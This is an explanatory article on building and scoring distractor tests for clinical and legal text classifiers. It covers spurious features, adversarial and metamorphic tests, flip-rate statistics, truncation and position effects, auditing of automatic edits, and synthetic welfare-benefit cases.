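# Testing whether clinical and legal text classifiers rely on distractor features

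## What a text classifier relies on, and why accuracy does not show it

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. In medicine and law, the texts are longer and the labels have more serious consequences. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test texts for which it outputs the label they treat as correct (the gold label). *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies, all of which used accuracy or a related measure. These measures show whether a label is right, but not which words produced it. A classifier can reach the right label by relying on a relative's illness or a ward's standard template, and it will then fail on patients for whom those clues suggest the wrong label.

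### Two tasks and two kinds of classifier

A common clinical task is to determine whether a patient has a disease according to their discharge summary, the document a hospital writes when a patient leaves. The 2008 i2b2 obesity challenge, a public competition, set this task for obesity and 15 related diseases. Systems had to label each disease as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned, as described in *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*.

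The legal counterpart is to predict from the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights whether the court found a violation. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) assembled about 11,500 such cases in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*. Each case is a list of facts, labelled positive if the court found a breach of any article or protocol of the European Convention on Human Rights.

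Most clinical and legal text classifiers are either fine-tuned encoders or prompted language models. A fine-tuned encoder starts as a network such as BERT, trained on a large body of text to predict hidden words from the words on either side. Researchers then add a small output layer that scores each possible label, and train the network further on documents that people have labelled. A prompted language model, such as GPT, has learned to predict the next word. The user gives it the document and a question in ordinary language, often without any labelled examples. A fixed table then converts the model's output word into a label. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning* (Alleva, Landi and colleagues, 2025) calls this table a verbalizer.

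Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models are both still in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted models on four standard benchmarks. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat an encoder on sentiment, but encoders beat most prompted models on genre and topic.

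A language model that picks option C in a medical exam question, or answers "guilty" when asked to play the judge, is also classifying. It chooses from a list fixed in advance, even if it explains its answer. The rule used to turn its free text into a label can affect its score. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether patients had each of 29 conditions and used another model to reduce the replies to yes or no. About 4% of the replies were missing or unusable. For one model the share was 65%, and counting those replies as mistakes lowered its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 58.7% to 5.4%.

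### Relevant content, distractors and spurious features

Suppose a classifier must decide from a clinical summary whether a patient has depression. The relevant content is the text that should determine the label under the medical standard for the task (or the legal standard, in law), such as a recorded diagnosis. A distractor is text that suggests a label but should not affect it, such as a sentence about the mother's depression. Intervening material is the text between or around the pieces of relevant content, such as four paragraphs on a hip operation between the psychiatric history and the medication list.

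A spurious feature is a property of texts that correlates with a label in the data but is not a valid reason for assigning it. For example, if most patients with depression come through one ward, that ward's note template will predict the diagnosis. A spurious feature is defined by a pattern across a dataset, whereas a distractor is a piece of text in one document, and a tester can write one that appears in no training document.

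Looking inside the classifier does not settle which of these it uses. Chalkidis and colleagues plotted one network's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it weighted each fact, for a case in which police had beaten the applicant for hours. The network gave high weight to the facts about the beating and the injuries, but also to the first fact, which seemed irrelevant, and to the name of the city. Chalkidis and colleagues warn that such weights fall far short of a justification a lawyer could trust. To find out whether the city's name affects the output, someone has to change the name and run the classifier again.

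### Two accounts of what makes a feature spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define spurious features purely statistically. They argue that in a task that requires real understanding of language, the probability of a label *y* given any single feature *x*ᵢ, such as the presence of one word, should be uniform. With two labels, this means *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5. They therefore count any single feature that predicts the label by itself as spurious. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They concede that a developer who only wants accurate labels for film reviews benefits from using it.

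The same paper shows why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose "amazing" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, but when a negative review contains it, the people collecting the data reject that review with probability *r* and draw another. For every positive review with the word, an average of 1 − *r* negative ones are kept, so the share of positive labels among reviews with the word becomes 1/(2 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 that is 67%. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the share and only makes the bias easier to detect. With a significance threshold of *z* = 1.96, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact when its share reaches about 60%, and a word that occurs 10,000 times when its share reaches about 51%.

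*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines a rival, causal account, in which a feature is spurious if it predicts the label but changing it would not change the label. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", written by someone from a population of reviewers who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The causal account therefore counts only "pizza" as spurious, while Gardner and colleagues count both words.

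Eisenstein builds a toy grammar to show that neither account implies the other. The grammar produces positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, but swapping the dish never changes the sentiment. The reverse can happen if positive reviews divide evenly between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the label by itself, so nothing counts as spurious under the statistical test, but changing either one reverses the label.

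Word counts are enough to apply the statistical account. The causal account requires a judgement about how an edit would affect the correct label, and Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition of spuriousness can do without such domain knowledge. Distractor tests follow the causal account. In a discharge summary, the word "depression" is spurious on the statistical account because "denies depression" is a common phrase, but a clinician would call the word relevant. The mother's depression should not change the patient's label, but this is a fact about the diagnostic task that cannot be learned from word frequencies.

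### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 notes, each with one of two possible labels. In 960 of them, the relevant content and some cue, such as the ward's template, point to the same label. In the other 40 they conflict, and the content is right. A classifier that uses only the cue and one that uses the content but errs at random on 4% of notes would both be 96% accurate.

| Classifier | 960 notes where cue and content agree | 40 notes where they conflict | All 1,000 notes |
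|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Uses the content, with 4% random errors | about 96% | about 96% | about 96% |

Overall accuracy does not distinguish the two classifiers on these notes, but it would at a second hospital that used the same template more widely. If 300 of 1,000 notes there contained conflicts, the first classifier's accuracy would drop to 70%, while the second's would stay at about 96%. A distractor test creates such conflicts by adding a cue for one label to a note whose content points to the other. This can make any of the 960 uninformative notes informative.

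Examples already in a dataset can also test a classifier if they contain a cue that usually goes with a different label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In their data the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but this alone does not prove that a classifier uses the word. They first checked whether the classifier still favoured the label associated with a cue when the correct label was different. Then they had a language model remove the cue while keeping the meaning, and measured how far the prediction shifted. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and the related model RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the same procedure found no cue that the classifiers exploited.

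### Where distractor tests come from

The idea developed in research on grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer and suggests a singular verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave a neural network the words before the verb in Wikipedia sentences and had it choose a singular or plural verb. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases. But a network that received only the common nouns was wrong in just 4.2%, so most of the sentences were a weak test of grammar.

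When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and the noun-only network's rose to 46.4%. A rule of agreeing with the most recent noun fails on every such sentence. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), 95% of the subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have no misleading noun between them, so these failures barely affect average scores. *How much complexity does an RNN architecture need to learn syntax-sensitive dependencies?* (2020) held the distance and the number of misleading nouns constant and found that accuracy rose as more of the intervening nouns agreed with the subject. Some of the network's correct answers evidently depended on nouns that are irrelevant to the verb's number.

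Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, constructed conflicts instead of using naturally occurring ones. The systems they tested answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. At the end of each paragraph, they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, they added "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Across 16 systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

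That figure is a worst case, because the procedure kept the most damaging of up to five sentences for each question. When one sentence was picked at random, the systems' scores still fell sharply (one from 80.0% to 46.9%), while human readers' scores fell from 92.6% to 89.2%. The human comparison matters because a sentence that also confused careful readers would be little evidence of a weakness particular to the system.

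*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) adapted this approach to classification. It pointed out that adding sentences like Jia and Liang's could change the relation between the two sentences being compared, and therefore the correct label. The paper instead added statements that are always true, which logically cannot change the relation. Appending "and false is not true" to the second sentence cut the strongest system's accuracy from 74.2% to 39.5%, where guessing gives 33%. Repeating "and true is true" five times after the first sentence, which adds little but length, cut it to 48.2%.

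In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned such experiments into a general method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. Minimum functionality tests are small sets of simple labelled examples. An invariance test checks that the prediction stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and a directional test checks that it moves in a stated direction after an edit that should change it. These last two need no gold labels, because they compare the classifier's outputs before and after the edit. In tweets about airlines, swapping one place name for another changed the sentiment predicted by Google's commercial system in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made the system's score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

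Later systems do better, but not on every task. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. On Jia and Liang's worst-case sentences, the best of the accurate models reached 84.1%, about ten points below its ordinary score, and sentiment classifiers held up well on their own challenge sets. But on the task of spotting duplicate questions, every model scored above 89% on the standard test and passed fewer than 45% of the CheckList tests, where passing a test required 95% accuracy. These models are several generations old, so the exact gaps are a poor guide to current systems. The results still show that a model can have high accuracy and fail on simple edits.

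### Why medicine and law are hard cases

Most of these tests used a sentence or a paragraph. The human-rights cases in the test set of Chalkidis and colleagues average 2,588 words and 45 facts, and the discharge notes that Mukherjee and colleagues drew from a Boston hospital have a median of 1,553 words. Length alone can keep relevant content out of a model's input. BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, and when Chalkidis and colleagues cut the cases to fit, its F1 score was 17.0%, below that of a coin toss. A version that processed the facts one by one and then combined them reached 82.0%.

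These documents also contain many details that are true but irrelevant. Templates and copied passages lengthen clinical notes, and Alleva and colleagues describe the relevant information in them as often sparse or scattered. Some details, such as tautologies, are obviously irrelevant, but others can be distractors for one question and relevant to another. A sister's diabetes, for example, does not belong in a record of which diseases the patient has, but it does bear on the patient's risk.

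The labels are open to dispute. Experts annotated the i2b2 summaries twice, once for what the text explicitly states and once for what a physician would infer from it, so a summary that lists insulin without naming diabetes may properly receive two different labels. Billing codes could replace expert labels, but they vary between institutions and omit secondary diagnoses. In law, *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) separates the articles that an applicant alleges a state has violated from those that the court finds violated. Predicting the alleged articles is close to identifying a topic, and a classifier can do it well without assessing whether the state violated them. The court's findings are also disputable, since other lawyers may think the judges were mistaken. An invariance test doesn't need a gold label, but someone must still judge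 that the edit is immaterial, and clinicians and lawyers can disagree about that too.

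## Building and scoring a distractor test without certain labels

A hospital with no labelled notes can still test whether mentions of relatives' illnesses cause errors in its classifier. A tester takes each note, adds a sentence about an illness in the patient's mother, and runs the classifier on both versions. If clinicians agree that the added sentence has no bearing on the correct label, but the classifier's output changes, then at least one of the two outputs must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

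### Checking a relation between two outputs

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu and explains it with squaring. A tester may not know the square of a long number, but does know that the number and its negative have the same square. If a program returns different results for the two, it has a bug. The method suits medicine, where some researchers argue that patient records contain no ground truth to check an output against.

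Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication from a condition on inputs to a condition on outputs. For a classifier *f* and two texts, it has the form:

*R*ᵢₙ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒᵤₜ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

In a distractor test, *x*₁ is the original note and *x*₂ is the same note with an added sentence. The input condition is that the added sentence has no bearing on the label, and the output condition is that *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). The tester counts an error when the input condition holds and the output condition does not. If a clinician would change the label because of the added sentence, the input condition is false, and a changed prediction is not evidence of an error.

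*Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) reviews the relations that researchers had used on text models and identifies three output conditions. Equivalence, the condition for an invariance test, requires the top-scoring label to be the same before and after the edit. Order, the usual condition for a directional test, requires a score to move in a stated direction, *s*(*y*) < *s*(*y*′), where *y* and *y*′ are the outputs before and after the edit and *s* might be the probability of "depression present". Similarity requires two free-text answers to be close in meaning, so it doesn't apply to a classifier with fixed labels.

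### Why invariance tests are not enough

A classifier passes every invariance test if it outputs the same label for every note, and trained classifiers can come close to doing this. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a small public encoder that takes a question, a list of options and a text, and outputs a probability for each option. On texts containing only office boilerplate, the released version chose the same one of three sentiment options 90.7% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on short texts always chose the same one. The fine-tuned version would get a perfect score on an invariance test that used such texts.

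Directional tests catch this failure. Suppose a note doesn't mention the patient's mood, so the correct label for depression is "unmentioned". Adding "Her mother takes sertraline for depression" should not change the label, but adding "She takes sertraline for depression" should change it to "present".

| Classifier | Sentence about the mother | Sentence about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "unmentioned" | passes | fails |
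| Outputs "present" if the word "depression" occurs | fails | passes |
| Connects the illness with the right person | passes | passes |

A directional test requires an edit whose effect the tester can predict. For added text whose effect is unknown, Manino and colleagues suggest adding the same sentence to two texts and checking that the classifier still ranks them in the same order. If it scores one film review as more positive than another, it should still do so after the tester adds "I watched this movie with my brother" to both. The researchers formed more than 112 million pairs from 10,605 reviews, and for each of six added texts, the classifier they tested reversed the order in at most 10% of pairs. Some reviews that it had plainly mislabelled were never in a reversed pair, so this test finds different errors from those that gold labels reveal. The test also assumes that the sentence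 should affect both texts alike, which can be false in medicine, where a family history may rightly matter more for one patient than for another.

### What 560,000 tests caught and missed

The largest study of the method on language models also had gold labels, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two ways of finding errors. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations and implemented 36 of them. The edits included adding a random sentence, misspelling a word and replacing words with their antonyms. They ran GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (stating how two named things are connected). Sampling 1,000 texts for each task gave 561,267 test groups, each containing an original text and its edited version or versions.

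| | Original answer matches the gold label | Original answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% of groups | about 27% |
| Relation fails | about 11% | about 10% |

In the 11% of groups where the relation failed although the original answer matched its label, the answer to the edited text was probably wrong. A labelled test of the original texts would have missed that error. More worrying, in 27% of groups the original answer was wrong but the model answered the edited text consistently, so the relation held and the metamorphic test missed the error. That is nearly three quarters of the roughly 37% of groups where the original answer was wrong. Metamorphic tests therefore work best alongside whatever labels a hospital or court can obtain.

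Failures were more common for some edits that should change the answer. Swapping in antonyms violated the relation in 27% of groups, compared with 11% for adding a random sentence. Both figures include false alarms. For example, an antonym in an irrelevant part of the text shouldn't change the answer, but the test counts an unchanged answer as a failure.

To estimate the rate of false alarms, Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the failures and judged 62% to be real errors. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all failures may differ. Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One automatic misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from free-text answers that differed in wording but not in meaning. This second problem doesn't arise when the model chooses from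 fixed labels, and Cho and colleagues found no cases of it in natural language inference. For text classifiers, the main task is therefore to get the edits right.

### Writing, placing and checking the distractor

Before seeing any output, the tester should write down what counts as evidence for each label. "Does this patient have depression?" is too vague, because it doesn't settle how to label a record that lists antidepressants but no diagnosis, or, in the case of diabetes, one that lists insulin but never mentions the disease. A usable rule might be to label depression "present" if the record states that the patient has a current diagnosis of depression or is being treated for it, and to ignore anything about relatives. Writing the rule first keeps the tester from adjusting it later to excuse or condemn the classifier.

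The distractor should point to one specific wrong label. A sentence about the mother's depression suggests "present", so it belongs in notes whose relevant content points to something else. The tester then writes neutral filler to match it:

| Version | Added sentence | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none |
| Distractor | Her mother takes sertraline for depression. | present |
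| Neutral filler | Her mother teaches geography to teenagers. | none |

Both sentences have six words and mention the mother. Matching them by tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes, would be more precise, since an uncommon drug name may take up several. The match matters because any added sentence makes the note longer, moves later text and interrupts the original writing. The filler has these effects too, so comparing the two versions better isolates the effect of the misleading content.

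The tester must put the two sentences in the same place and should repeat the comparison at several places. Position alone can determine which of two passages the classifier follows. Khan and T joined pairs of short texts with different sentiments, and the released version of Laya followed the later text in 68% of pairs and the earlier one in 32%. When 100 to 400 tokens of boilerplate separated the texts, it followed each about equally often. A distractor that always comes directly after the relevant content could therefore seem to affect the label more than it would elsewhere.

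Experts then check that the correct label has not changed. Different experts label the original and edited notes, or the same experts label both versions weeks apart, without knowing which version they are reading. This is better than asking them whether the inserted sentence matters, which leads them toward the answer the tester wants. The tester drops any note whose label changes, and either drops or separately reports those on which the experts disagree. The medical studies described below also relied on expert review of the inserted sentences.

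Finally, the tester runs all three versions with the same model, settings and instructions. Cho and colleagues held the prompt constant because if the instructions change along with the note, either could have caused a flip.

### Scoring the results

For each note, let *x* be the original, *d* the version with the distractor and *u* the version with neutral filler. Let *t* be the label that the distractor suggests, and *n* the number of notes. The flip rates are:

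- FR(*d*) = (number of notes where *f*(*d*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *n*
- FR(*u*) = (number of notes where *f*(*u*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *n*

The excess over neutral filler is FR(*d*) − FR(*u*).

Suppose 30 of 200 notes flip with the distractor and 12 flip with the filler, including 7 that flip with both. The flip rates are 15% and 6%, so the excess is 9 percentage points.

| | Flips with filler | Does not flip with filler | Total |
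|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with distractor | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Does not flip with distractor | 5 | 165 | 170 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Could an excess of 9 points be chance? Each note appears in both conditions, so the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the notes that behave differently in the two conditions. Here 23 notes flip with the distractor alone and 5 with the filler alone. If the distractor had no more effect than the filler, the 28 notes would divide roughly evenly. With *b* = 23 and *c* = 5, the test statistic is:

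(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 18² / 28 ≈ 11.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The exact version of the test, which directly calculates the probability of a split this uneven, gives *p* ≈ 0.0009. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from 4 to 14 points, so the test gives good evidence of an effect but only a rough estimate of its size.

The calculation assumes that the notes are independent. If each note appears with five different distractors, the table has 1,000 entries from only 200 notes. Khan and T had this problem when they compared two versions of Laya on 7,080 requests built from 177 texts. McNemar's test gave *p* = 0.003 for a difference of 1.9 points. When they resampled whole texts, keeping all 40 requests for each text together, the 95% interval ran from −4.4 to +9.1 points, and they treated the difference as noise.

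### Flips towards the suggested label

A flip is stronger evidence of distraction if it goes to the label that the distractor suggests. The corresponding rate is:

TFR(*d*) = (number of notes where *f*(*x*) ≠ *t* and *f*(*d*) = *t*) / (number of notes where *f*(*x*) ≠ *t*)

The denominator leaves out notes that already had the suggested label, because they cannot flip towards it. The tester calculates TFR(*u*) for the filler in the same way and subtracts it.

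Suppose the classifier labelled 40 of the 200 original notes "present". Of the other 160, 24 (15%) change to "present" with the distractor and 4 (2.5%) with the filler. This excess of 12.5 points fits the explanation that the classifier attributes the mother's illness to the patient. If the distractor had changed only 5 of the 160 to "present", the overall excess could still be 9 points, but it would need a different explanation, perhaps that the drug name makes the text unusual.

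This happened in the stress test by Naik and colleagues, which added the phrase "and false is not true" to suggest contradiction through the word "not". Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average across six systems, which alone would have wrongly suggested that the systems treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. But wrong predictions of contradiction did not increase. The systems instead wrongly predicted "neutral" more often, probably because the extra words made the two sentences less alike.

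When the classifier outputs probabilities, the tester can also measure how much the distractor raises the probability of *t*. A rise from 10% to 45% is large but may not flip the label, though the same distractor could flip a note that starts closer to the threshold.

### Models whose output varies

Prompted language models can give different answers to the same text. According to Cho and colleagues, some can do so even when the user sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. If a model outputs "present" for a note with probability *p* and "absent" otherwise, two runs on the same note disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* = 0.9. A tester who ran each version of a note only once could mistake this disagreement for the effect of a distractor.

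Testers can measure this randomness by running the unedited notes again and reporting how many labels change. If 8 of the 200 notes (4%) flip on the second run, most of the 6% flip rate with filler is probably due to randomness rather than longer text. Subtracting the filler rate removes this noise on average, provided it is similar in both conditions, but the noise still widens the confidence interval. Taking the majority label from five runs of each version reduces the noise. At *p* = 0.9, two such majorities disagree less than 2% of the time.

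Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed groups nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern for finding faults. That is reasonable when a single bad answer is worth knowing about, but the randomness is too large to ignore when estimating a flip rate.

Repeating a test does not reveal a faulty edit. Among the failures that Cho and colleagues had checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a faulty edit recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of real errors. If an added sentence changes the correct answer, a good classifier will change its answer in every run.

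### Length, position and truncation

Some flips occur because the added distractor pushes other text past the model's length limit, whatever the distractor means. Laya's default limit of 512 tokens covers the question, the options and the text. A question with three sentiment options uses 26 tokens and a closing marker uses one, leaving 485 for the text. The software drops any text beyond that.

Khan and T measured the loss of accuracy by placing short labelled texts at chosen positions in 1,800-token documents. A version of Laya fine-tuned on long documents was right 75.1% of the time when the relevant text began at token 400 and 27.7% when it began at token 500. The output did not reveal the loss, since the released version's average confidence was 0.57 whether the relevant text was inside the limit or beyond it.

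Truncation can distort a distractor test in either direction. A distractor near the start of a note may flip the label only because it pushes the relevant content past the input limit. A distractor at the end of a long note may be cut off, so the classifier passes the test without processing it. A warning that the text was too long doesn't show which text was lost. In Khan and T's experiment, only a third of the requests that exceeded the limit had lost the relevant text. The tester has to check which tokens reached the classifier in each version.

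Even when the whole document fits within the token limit, the position of the added text matters. Khan and T raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and lengthened the documents from 400 to 1,200 tokens. The accuracy of the version trained on long documents barely changed when the relevant text stayed near the start, but fell from 83% to 72% when the relevant text came at the very end, after all the added text. A study that put its distractors before the relevant text and its filler after it would therefore report an excess effect from the distractors, even if distractors and filler had the same effect in the same position.

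The type of added text also mattered. Khan and T added 800 tokens of several kinds to the same labelled texts, again without cutting anything off, and averaged the results over positions.

| Added text | Accuracy of the released version |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Encyclopedia-style sentences | 57% |
| Office boilerplate | 52% |
| Texts from other classification tasks | 42% |

Adding texts from other tasks caused a loss of 37 points compared with adding no text. Their resemblance to real inputs doesn't explain all of that loss, because boilerplate of the same length caused a loss of 27 points. The loss from the texts from other tasks was 10 points larger than the loss from boilerplate and 15 points larger than the loss from the encyclopedia sentences. Because the estimated effect of resemblance depends on the filler used for comparison, it is sensible to use at least two kinds.

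Filler can also favour a label by accident. For example, a long stretch of boilerplate might push a sentiment classifier towards "neutral" because it contains no sentiment. Running the classifier on the filler alone shows which label it favours. These experiments used one small model, machine-written texts and labels from another language model, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to hospital notes, but tests on those notes still need to control length, position and type.

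### Edits that do not do what they claim

Automatic editing makes it easier to build large tests, but someone has to read the edited texts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether language models recognise that a medical question lacks essential details. The task was open-ended conversation rather than classification, but it also depended on edited text. A program deleted the second half of the user's last message and was supposed to take account of sentence boundaries. Afrasyab read 33 of the shortened messages. In 24, the cut fell mid-word. In 14, the question was still answerable, and 7 were requests such as rewriting a text, for which caution about missing clinical facts was the wrong standard.

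The faulty edits also affected the results. The study compared how language models and human raters, most of them independent clinicians, judged whether an answer showed appropriate caution. The models approved 21 percentage points more often than the human consensus across all 50 answers in the sample, and 29 points more often across the 28 answers to clinical questions that had really lost essential information. Afrasyab did the audit alone, and another reader might sort some of the messages differently.

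Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) used a larger group of readers in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*. Ten people with medical degrees or medical training each judged 50 edited clinical texts. Thirty of the texts had edits that should rarely affect meaning, such as typing errors, repeated words and standard abbreviations. By majority vote, 87% of these kept their meaning and 3% changed it, and the vote on the rest was tied.

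The other 20 texts had words deleted, negated, reordered or replaced with supposed synonyms. Only 30% of these kept their meaning, while 25% had a different meaning and 40% no longer made sense. The 30% is low partly because negation is supposed to change the meaning. Errors in the synonyms are harder to notice. The program chose words that occur in similar contexts, and one replacement turned "able to tolerate procedure" into "able to tolerate therapy". A classifier could well be right to change its label after that edit. Moradi and colleagues corrected or discarded the riskier edits by hand until they had 200 usable examples for each method and dataset.

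The readers' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so one clinician's approval is weak assurance that an edit is harmless. Like Jia and Liang, Naik and colleagues checked whether the added text confused people. Three annotators labeled the edited sentence pairs, and their labels matched the gold labels in 91% of cases when "and true is true" was added once, and in 85% when it was added five times. Agreement on ordinary pairs was similar, so the awkward wording did not explain why the systems failed.

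An edit can read naturally and still fail as a distractor because experts consider it informative. The mother's sertraline, like a sister's diabetes, is relevant to the patient's own risk. If the task's wording allows for judging risk, some changed predictions will be clinically justified.

A few such notes can change the conclusion. Suppose the experts would change the label in 10 of the 200 notes in the worked example, and all 10 are among the 23 that flipped only with the distractor. Without them, 20 of 190 notes flip with the distractor and 12 with the filler. The excess falls from 9 percentage points to 4.2. McNemar's statistic, now based on 13 notes that flipped only with the distractor and 5 that flipped only with the filler, drops to about 3.6 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The experts should review every note before anyone sees the classifier's output, because reviewing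 only the notes that flipped can only make the classifier look better.

### Training on the distractor

Developers who find that a phrase misleads their classifier can add examples containing it to the training data. Naik and colleagues tried this with "and false is not true". They copied every training example, added the phrase to the copy and retrained two systems on the combined data. They then tested both systems on ordinary sentence pairs, pairs with the same phrase, and pairs with a new phrase, "and green is not red".

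One system, a simple recurrent network, learned to cope with the particular words added in training but not with irrelevant additions in general. After retraining, its accuracy was 70.2% on ordinary pairs and 68.9% on pairs with the training phrase, up from 51.4%, but only 49.0% on pairs with the new phrase. The other system, which had been the most accurate before retraining, lost nearly eight percentage points on ordinary pairs and scored about 50% with either phrase.

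Khan and T saw a broader but still limited improvement when they fine-tuned Laya on relevant text surrounded by office boilerplate. This version was 19.2 points more accurate than the one trained only on short texts when the test documents contained new boilerplate, and 13.2 points more accurate when they contained encyclopedia sentences, a kind of text it had not seen in training. It was no more accurate when the distractors were texts from other classification tasks, which look most like something the model should classify (−2.0 points, with an interval that included zero). A classifier trained to ignore one hospital's standard template could likewise still be misled by a paragraph about another patient, so a test after retraining needs different kinds of distractors as well as new wording.

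## Legal cases generated from known rules

A tester who edits real documents needs experts to confirm whether each edit changes the correct label. Some legal researchers avoid this by writing down a legal rule, generating cases from it, and calculating each gold label from the rule. They can then generate cases in which the label depends on a single condition, and check whether a classifier has learned that condition.

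### A benefit with six conditions

An early example is *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), in which Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit for elderly people who visit their spouse in hospital and trained small neural networks to decide who was eligible. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. A person is eligible if all six of these conditions hold:

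1. The person has reached pension age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The person paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

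Bench-Capon trained three networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Each case was a row of 64 values rather than sentences. Twelve values recorded facts used in the rule, such as age and distance, and the other 52 had no bearing on eligibility. All three networks classified about 99% of new cases correctly.

Bench-Capon's method of generating ineligible cases made this result less impressive than it looks. He made each ineligible person fail a chosen condition and filled in the remaining facts at random, so the average ineligible person failed 4.1 of the six conditions. A classifier could get 98.95% of the cases right using only four conditions. When he then generated harder cases, in which every ineligible person failed exactly one condition, the same networks scored between 72% and 77%.

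### How a network can ignore a condition and score 99%

For example, suppose a classifier applies the first five conditions perfectly but ignores the sixth, which concerns distance. It makes a mistake only when someone meets the first five and fails the sixth.

An ordinary set of 2,400 cases contains 1,200 ineligible people, and the generator makes 200 of them fail the distance condition. It picks their other facts at random, so few of them meet all the other conditions:

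| Condition | Chance that a random person meets it |
|---|---|
| Pension age | 38% |
| Four of five contributions | 19% |
| Spouse of the patient | 50% |
| Not absent from the UK | 50% |
| Capital below £3,000 | 30% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.5%, or one person in the 200. The classifier rejects everyone who is ineligible for another reason, so it makes about one mistake in 2,400 cases, for an accuracy of 99.96%. On single-failure cases, it would wrongly accept all 200 people who fail the distance condition, and its accuracy would be 91.7%.

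Steging and colleagues built two test sets that show the problem more directly. In one, every person meets the first five conditions, and only the distance and the type of patient vary. Half of these people are eligible, so a classifier that ignores distance gets 50% accuracy. In the other, only age and sex vary. The table shows average accuracy over 50 runs for one of their three network designs, and the other two gave similar results.

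| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Only age and sex vary | Only distance and patient type vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

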